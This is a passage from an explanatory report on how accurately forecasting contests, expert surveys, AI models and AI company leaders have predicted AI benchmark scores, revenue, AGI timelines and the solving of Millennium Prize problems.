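Automatic tests also miss much of what makes code acceptable. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on projects from the trial, could often get the main function of a task right. But the agents typically left out important documentation and tests and broke the project's style rules. Many of these attempts would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code works, but a project's reviewers would send them back.

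Scores can be far lower when people judge the whole result. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which evaluators compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. Many of the projects involve architecture, animation or other design work, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects work other than software. The best result was 2.5% when the index was released, and some of the increase comes from better scaffolds.

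## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores

Economists and machine-learning experts both misjudged how AI would affect programmers in METR's first trial. Benchmark scores should be easier to forecast, since past scores are public and the answer is a single number. Forecasters have competed to predict them since 2021. They greatly underestimated progress in the first two contests. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer, but many of those for 2026 have again been too low.

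### The 2021 contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting company. According to his 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, forecasters had to predict the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of exam-style questions.

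The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. The result for June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress that they expected to take four years took one. On MMLU they forecast 57%, and the result was 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition. Those results were within the range they had considered plausible, though towards its edge.

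The forecasters predicted that MATH scores would rise by 0.67 on the logit scale in the first year. The scores rose by 2.61, so the forecasters predicted about a quarter of the gain.

The forecasters had very little to extrapolate from. According to a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's first review, the only results on MATH in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Neither model had used chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its working, or self-consistency, in which it solves a problem many times and gives the most common answer. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, used both and had extra training on scientific text. Google announced Minerva in the last days of June 2022 and listed the previous best published score as 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high if the contest had ended a week earlier.

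Hypermind's website may also have made the intervals too narrow, because it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. One forecaster estimated a 40% chance that, without this limit, their 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. They thought the MATH result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit.

### The 2022 tournament

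The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts as participants. It focused mainly on the risk of human extinction, but also included questions about the best AI scores by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of questions about long texts), and about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students.

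In 2025 the institute compared these forecasts with the results. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached by June 2025 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached by June 2025 | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached by June 2025 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

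The experts' median forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Forecasters in 2021 had the excuse that nobody had yet seen a jump like Minerva's, but that result was public for most of the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters did worse than the experts, possibly because they usually start from how rarely big changes happen, which works well in politics but badly in a field that changes as fast as AI.

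Steinhardt's contest shows the same split. Steinhardt had also underestimated progress in 2021, and in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts to see whether they would do better. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus (a forecasting platform) and the 2022 tournament. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary of the comparison, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

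### The survey for 2025

The survey of 421 people about 2025 was the work of AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. These are all its median forecasts for benchmarks and revenue:

| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 144% |
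| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 99% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |

The last column uses logits for percentages, logarithms for revenue and plain differences for RE-Bench. A figure above 100% means respondents expected too much. By this measure, even the worst forecast in the table was twice as good as the 2021 forecast for MATH.

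The respondents' intervals were also well calibrated for the benchmarks. About a third of respondents gave 80% intervals, and an average of 81% of these contained the result across the five benchmarks. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, but it was only 58% for revenue. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its review, so the share for that benchmark may be based on the older result.

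A forecast can be accurate partly by luck. FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 2% when the survey opened. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30 points below the eventual result, and the median from after it was around 10 points above. The accurate figure of 40% came from pooling these two groups, whose medians missed in opposite directions.

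OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its developers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live websites, so the year's starting and final scores don't measure quite the same thing.

### Who answered, and what they knew

AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and its X account. Of the 421, 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters put the chance that such AI would be extremely bad for humanity above 10%. Their views were therefore closer to those in AI 2027 than to the average AI researcher's, and some of the people who wrote AI 2027 took part. One of them, Kokotajlo, came 41st of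 the 413 people ranked and eighth of the 138 who had answered before the o3 announcement, according to Lifland in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces the background information that respondents saw, which gave the best AI scores at the time and, where possible, human scores. On RE-Bench, the median skilled engineer scored 0.66 in eight hours and the top tenth scored at least 1.22. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the OSWorld tasks. Respondents expected AI to close most of the gap to people on both benchmarks, and on OSWorld it closed the whole gap.

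Some of the starting figures were out of date. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same logit gain from 45%, they would have forecast 71% instead of 62%. The old figure may therefore account for nearly half of the 20-point error. Many respondents also thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability, for fear of scrutiny.

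The revenue question had the same problem. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) lists the other figures that respondents saw, including OpenAI's revenue, which rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, the latest figure given. Growth at this pace for the next 16 months would have taken the combined total to about $24 billion. Respondents could have used these figures to make a much better forecast, though it would still have been too low.

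Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Respondents with short timelines forecast higher scores on FrontierMath, but neither optimists nor pessimists were consistently closer across benchmarks, because the median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench.

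Someone can also expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who disagrees with Lifland largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. The survey measured only how well people forecast the scores, so it couldn't show which of the two was right.

### The rating for biological risk

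Of the three rises in OpenAI's risk ratings, respondents had given the lowest probability, 30%, to the one from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a model rated high had to either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a known kind.

Many respondents argued that the first condition was hard to meet, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model had to meet only one condition, and respondents did not expect models to help non-experts as much as they did. Weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this condition by the end of the year. Superforecasters and biologists have similarly underestimated AI's abilities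 in virology.

The question also made little allowance for changes at OpenAI, which replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. The final "yes" therefore required a judgement about whether the new rating meant the same as the old one. A parallel question about AI's power to persuade people never got an answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

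### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of December. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 contest, published forecasts about several of the same topics on the blog Planned Obsolescence. These forecasts are a useful check because Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in 2025.

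| Quantity | Start of 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | About 40 hours (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| FrontierMath, original problems | 40.7% | About 80% | 94% (September) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

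The FrontierMath and revenue results come from Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Results passed all three capability forecasts with weeks or months of the year left, and revenue has very probably passed $110 billion as well. Cotra had allowed for much of this by giving wide ranges, and the revenue range reached $300 billion at the 80% point.

Cotra also described ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Cotra checked them in August and judged, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, a year after every model failed the hardest problem. Claude models had also finished two Pokémon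 games. But no AI had organized a 100-guest wedding from start to finish, and Cotra wasn't sure that one had managed a child's birthday party. Cotra points out that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the survey's own questions. In March, the odds on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172, close to November's 174. The odds on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a doubling time of about 3.9 months, compared with the 3.6 months reported in November. However, the survey's rule fits a line only through the record-setting models of the previous 12 months, so its final figure may differ. The traders also had an advantage over people who answered in January, because by March they had seen Claude Opus 4.6's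 12-hour horizon.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and this panel did worse. Todd, who is a member, forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast lower scores, but models had passed 32% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an expert forecast of 14% for 2026. According to Todd, the best score was already 53% before 2026 began.

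Later forecasts were not much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. By Todd's account, models reached three hours in the same month the survey opened.

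Todd traces the errors in his early forecasts to two causes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also thought in percentage points when scores were low. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and a second doubling would take the score to 8%, not 6%.

### AI models as forecasters

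AI models have also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances from eight fields, including new records on AI benchmarks. The models had to date advances that became public after their training data ended. The median error was late for every model, ranging from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

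The models were better at dating advances in AI than in other sciences. The study's score for dates is exp(-0.1 × d), where d is the error in months, so an exact date scores 1 and an error of seven months scores about 0.5. The models averaged 0.48 on AI, compared with 0.27 in biology and 0.20 in chemistry.

One question was about a real future score. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, was 79.6%, the researchers asked the models to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A simple extrapolation would have come close, since the required logit gain of 0.22 takes about six weeks at OSWorld's 2025 pace and ten weeks at its slower pace in early 2026.

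People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same background material on 100 AI advances. Their judgments about whether an advance would happen were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and they scored 0.65 on dates, compared with 0.54. But Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the events had happened. They told participants to skip any events they recognized, but participants may still have half remembered some of the others. GPT-4o was also two years old by the time the participants were recruited.

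Newer systems that search for information and combine several models do much better on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers one such test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a tiny gap, well within what chance could produce, between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. Neither contest was specifically about AI progress, so they don't show whether these systems would also predict benchmark records later than they actually occur.

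### Better forecasters or easier questions?

The 2025 respondents clearly did better than the 2021 forecasters, and some of this looks like skill. The fairest comparison is between MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath before the o3 announcement, since in both cases scores were very low and a new technique was about to raise them sharply. The median early FrontierMath forecast was roughly 11%, which implied about half of the eventual change on the logit scale, compared with a quarter for the 2021 MATH forecasts.

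But most respondents in the 2025 contest had an easier task than the 2021 forecasters. Two-thirds of those ranked answered after o3 had shown what reasoning models could do. Companies were releasing models more often than in 2021, so the result depended less on whether one paper appeared before the deadline. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were already in the middle of the range.

It isn't clear that the respondents beat a simple trend line either. The best OSWorld score was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% by that autumn. A straight line through the logits of these two scores reaches 61% at the end of 2025 if the second score dates from the end of November, and 70% if it dates from a month earlier. The median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents came closer to the result than the late-2024 trend did.

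Accuracy may depend as much on who takes part as on the year. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and mostly expected it to advance fast, which matched what happened in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started answering similar questions in mid-2025 and still guessed far too low. Metaculus also ran the 2025 questions, with about a dozen forecasters or fewer on each. Their forecasts were closer on Cybench (70.3%) and OSWorld (70.8%), but they made the same mistakes on SWE-bench Verified (89.3%) and revenue ($16.3 billion). They could revise their forecasts during the year, so their better figures may reflect later information more than skill.

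The superforecasters on the panel no longer expect the slowest progress of any group. In spring 2026, their median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

Almost all of these forecasts looked only a year or two ahead. The main exception is the 2021 contest, which asked for scores four years ahead, about as far as 2030 is from now. Its forecasters predicted a top score of about 50% on the MATH benchmark in June 2025, but by then the best models scored above 95%.

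## Expert surveys on when AI will match people

Contest organizers can usually score a benchmark forecast within a year or two. In surveys, AI researchers forecast something vaguer and further off, the date when machines will be able to do all the work that people do. The best-known answer is 2047, from an October 2023 survey. Other respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their answer was 2116.

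### From three guesses to a curve

Both dates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two surveys. The 2,778 participants in 2023 had all recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, regardless of when it would be adopted. The survey defined this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

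Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve for waiting times that can have a long tail of late dates. Its height t years from now is

f(t) = t^(a-1) × exp(-t/b) / (b^a × Γ(a)),

where a sets the shape, b stretches the curve over time, and the gamma function Γ(a) helps scale the total probability to 1. The area under the curve up to year t is the person's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Finally, the researchers averaged these probabilities across all respondents for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

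The average can be misleading when respondents disagree. In the simplest case, with a = 1, the probability of arrival within t years is 1 - exp(-t/b). The table applies this formula to three imaginary respondents.

| Respondent | 50% chance within | Within 2 years | Within 18 years | Within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | 24% | 92% | 100% |
| B | 20 years | 7% | 46% | 88% |
| C | 100 years | 1% | 12% | 34% |
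| Average | 18 years | 11% | 50% | 74% |

Respondent A accounts for three-quarters of the 11% chance of arrival within two years. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 was 10%. That figure may likewise come more from a minority who expected it very soon than from a general belief that it was possible but unlikely.

### How far the dates moved

These are the dates by which the average reached 50% in each survey:

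| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year over the first six years, then by 13 years in just over a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but researchers from the added ones held similar views to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

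Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though the dates for 11 tasks moved later. Fifteen of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey now had later dates than in 2016.

### One survey, five dates

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of its timing questions. Half gave dates for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Because the groups were random, this 17-year gap must come almost entirely from the wording, and it is larger than the 13-year shift that made the survey famous.

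Grace and colleagues also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance their respondents' own fields had covered during their careers. Extending that pace gives a third estimate. The 2023 survey therefore contains at least five dates for roughly the same event:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents fill in dates | 2040 |
| Past progress in the respondent's own field, extended | 2042 |
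| All tasks, both versions combined | 2047 |
| All tasks, respondents fill in probabilities | 2057 |
| All occupations | 2116 |

The last row is the hardest to defend. In all three surveys, the date for machines doing every occupation was more than 60 years after the date for every task. But an occupation consists of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

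Grace and colleagues don't know why. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. This could also have affected the answers, though hardly by 69 years.

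Sarma and colleagues explain the gap differently. They write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would make the two dates compatible, but it doesn't match the questionnaire, where the instruction in both cases was to "think feasibility, not adoption".

More likely, most researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, using cues in the question. If so, the exact year means little. Changes between surveys are more informative because the answers changed while the wording stayed the same. Among respondents who gave dates, the shift between 2022 and 2023 was very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.0001).

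### The 2026 update

The newest large set of dates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The panel has about 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff, and policy researchers. This is the same panel whose benchmark forecasts were too low.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

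These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but it suggests that 2050 is about seven years too early as the date by which experts give AGI an overall chance of 50%.

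Superforecasters used to be much more sceptical. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. But they used a Metaculus definition that includes robotics, whereas the 2026 question left out physical work, so some of the apparent change comes from an easier target.

The panel has also raised its estimate of AI's effect on society. Superforecasters and experts rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. These averages include only people who answered both times, so the rise can't come from a change in who took part.

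### What company leaders expect

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He has used the term to mean an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do.

Anthropic went further, telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that such systems would also carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on their own and run as millions of copies.

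| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work independently | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Legg, 2026 | Do the mental tasks people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Outperform top-tenth professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
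| LEAP experts, 2026 | Outperform top-tenth professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. Legg's milestone is easier than the panel's, since an AI could match an ordinary person at most mental tasks and still be worse than a good tax lawyer. Legg and the panel could both be right, but only if the two milestones are two decades apart.

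Harder milestones often don't have later dates, as they would if definitions explained most of the differences between forecasts. Anthropic's description is at least roughly as demanding as the panel's, yet its date is more than 20 years earlier. The AI Impacts definition is harder to meet than the panel's because it includes physical work, but AI Impacts respondents gave a slightly earlier date than the panel's experts, and did so before most of the progress of the past three years.

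Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

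### Making Anthropic's forecast checkable

Anthropic's description was vague enough that people could disagree about whether powerful AI had arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turned it into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, do the same for the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most fields, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong.

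Redwood Research interpreted Anthropic as implying a probability of about 50%, and gave its own estimate as 6%. Both figures use the same definition, so the gap reflects a disagreement about AI.

To test Anthropic's prediction before 2027, Redwood Research worked out what should happen along the way if the prediction was right. It compressed the events of AI 2027 into 60% of the time. By June 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take an Anthropic employee two weeks. By September, it would usually succeed at tasks that take many months, and engineers would work five times as fast. By December, it would do nearly all research engineering.

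Progress has been much slower than in that timeline. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate how models do on a company's internal tasks. Halving METR's latest figure of about a working week gives about 20 hours, compared with the months in the timeline. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which is also far from full automation.

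However, Redwood Research's alternative was too cautious. Redwood Research expected a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, based on METR's long-run trend, but METR reported more than twice that in November. The outcome so far is between the two views, and closer to Redwood Research's on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic's forecast could still partly come true. Amodei's essay listed proving unsolved theorems among the abilities of powerful AI, and models can now do this at the highest level, but they have also failed to meet Epoch AI's ordinary standards for staff work. A single date for "powerful AI" doesn't capture such uneven abilities well.

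### A test on famous mathematics problems

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but the same experts have answered questions about nearer events. One question was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially assist in solving one. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median answers. Its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the answers of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the project.

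| By | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

An AI system solved one of the problems 51 weeks after the survey closed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and that the proof passed a formal check in the proof-checking language Lean.

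Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid.

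Even so, the panel's question remains unresolved. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, and the prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof published in early 2027 could not qualify before early 2029. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to recognition, and a similar wait would last until 2034. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but says that human understanding of it still has a long way to go, and defends the institute's "unhurried" evaluation.

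The official score may therefore depend more on when the institute recognizes a proof than on AI. If the institute recognizes one of the proofs in time for the 2030 question, the median expert's 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% gets 0.36, so Mayland does better. If it takes longer, the scores are 0.04 and 0.16, and the experts do better even though AI had already done what they considered unlikely.

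The two-year rule only partly excuses the experts. Mayland noticed that the rule made recognition by 2027 almost impossible, because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. The median expert still gave 10%, which suggests that many ignored the rule and estimated when AI would find a proof. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline, though one such event doesn't prove poor calibration.

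Other forecasts were similar. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected only a few of 39 tasks to take AI more than a decade, and solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of them. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question requires a peer-reviewed solution by an AI working independently.

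On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers set a new model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The model had been in training only since late August, so outside forecasters could not have known about it.

One company leader, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, came close. In January 2025 he said that the company and a group of mathematicians were near to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Another company solved it two months after the end of that range. Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's statement, and it was the biggest influence on Mayland's forecast. Those who gave low probabilities mostly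 didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

The sceptics relied on two other arguments. One was that only one such problem had been solved in 25 years, but that rate is a poor guide once AI is also working on them. The other was that such problems need deep new concepts that current AI can't produce. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are strong evidence against this.

Fast progress was also easiest to expect in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, as several of the more optimistic panelists said in 2025. If the panel underestimated progress in mathematics, that doesn't mean its 2050 date for all non-physical jobs is wrong by a similar margin, since most of those jobs have no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

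Not all forecasters underestimate AI progress. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, asked about a solution before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave it a 1% chance, which was reasonable. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, checked a collection of predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated how far AI would advance. The predictions were a convenience sample, and people who publish bold predictions may be unusually optimistic. Survey respondents, by contrast, give forecasts whether or not they have anything striking to say.

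### The case for surveys and the case against

One of the main arguments for surveys is that they reach a broader group than public debate does. Public debate draws on the people with the strongest opinions, and company leaders have a financial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had recently published at six AI research venues and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Surveys also cover obstacles that trend lines leave out, such as cost and regulation. A panel like LEAP records people's reasons as well, so readers can later check which arguments failed.

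One reason to doubt these surveys is that most respondents know AI but have no practice at forecasting it. Averages also don't show how little the respondents agree. On the Millennium Prize question, the median chance by 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in October 2023, and a journal published them two years later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's update closed in May 2026, before AI had solved either problem.

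Reporting the answers correctly is also difficult. Some LEAP questions ask panelists to predict what other panelists will believe, because no outside source can settle questions such as whether AGI exists. Someone who thinks fast progress is impossible might still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it has happened, so an average answer of 25% does not mean a 25% chance of fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first described one such result as the probability of the outcome itself. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected its report after readers objected.

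For plans that run to 2030, the median date matters less than the probability assigned to the next few years. Survey estimates of that probability are also unreliable, because a few confident respondents can supply most of it, as respondent A did in the example. A planner would learn more from the share of experts who expect AGI by 2030, and from whether that share is growing, than from a median two decades beyond the plan.

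## Projections from computing power and algorithmic progress

Projections from inputs estimate when developers will have enough money, chips, electricity and data, and good enough algorithms, to build AI with a given level of capability. Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrive at a date, but these projections state their assumptions, so readers can check each one against later data. The best-known projection of this kind, from 2020, was close on spending and hardware. Its estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, which made its date for human-level AI roughly a decade later than it would otherwise have been.

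### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated when AI would become transformative, meaning "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future" (Cold Takes, *Forecasting transformative AI*). Cotra discussed the model behind the estimate in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

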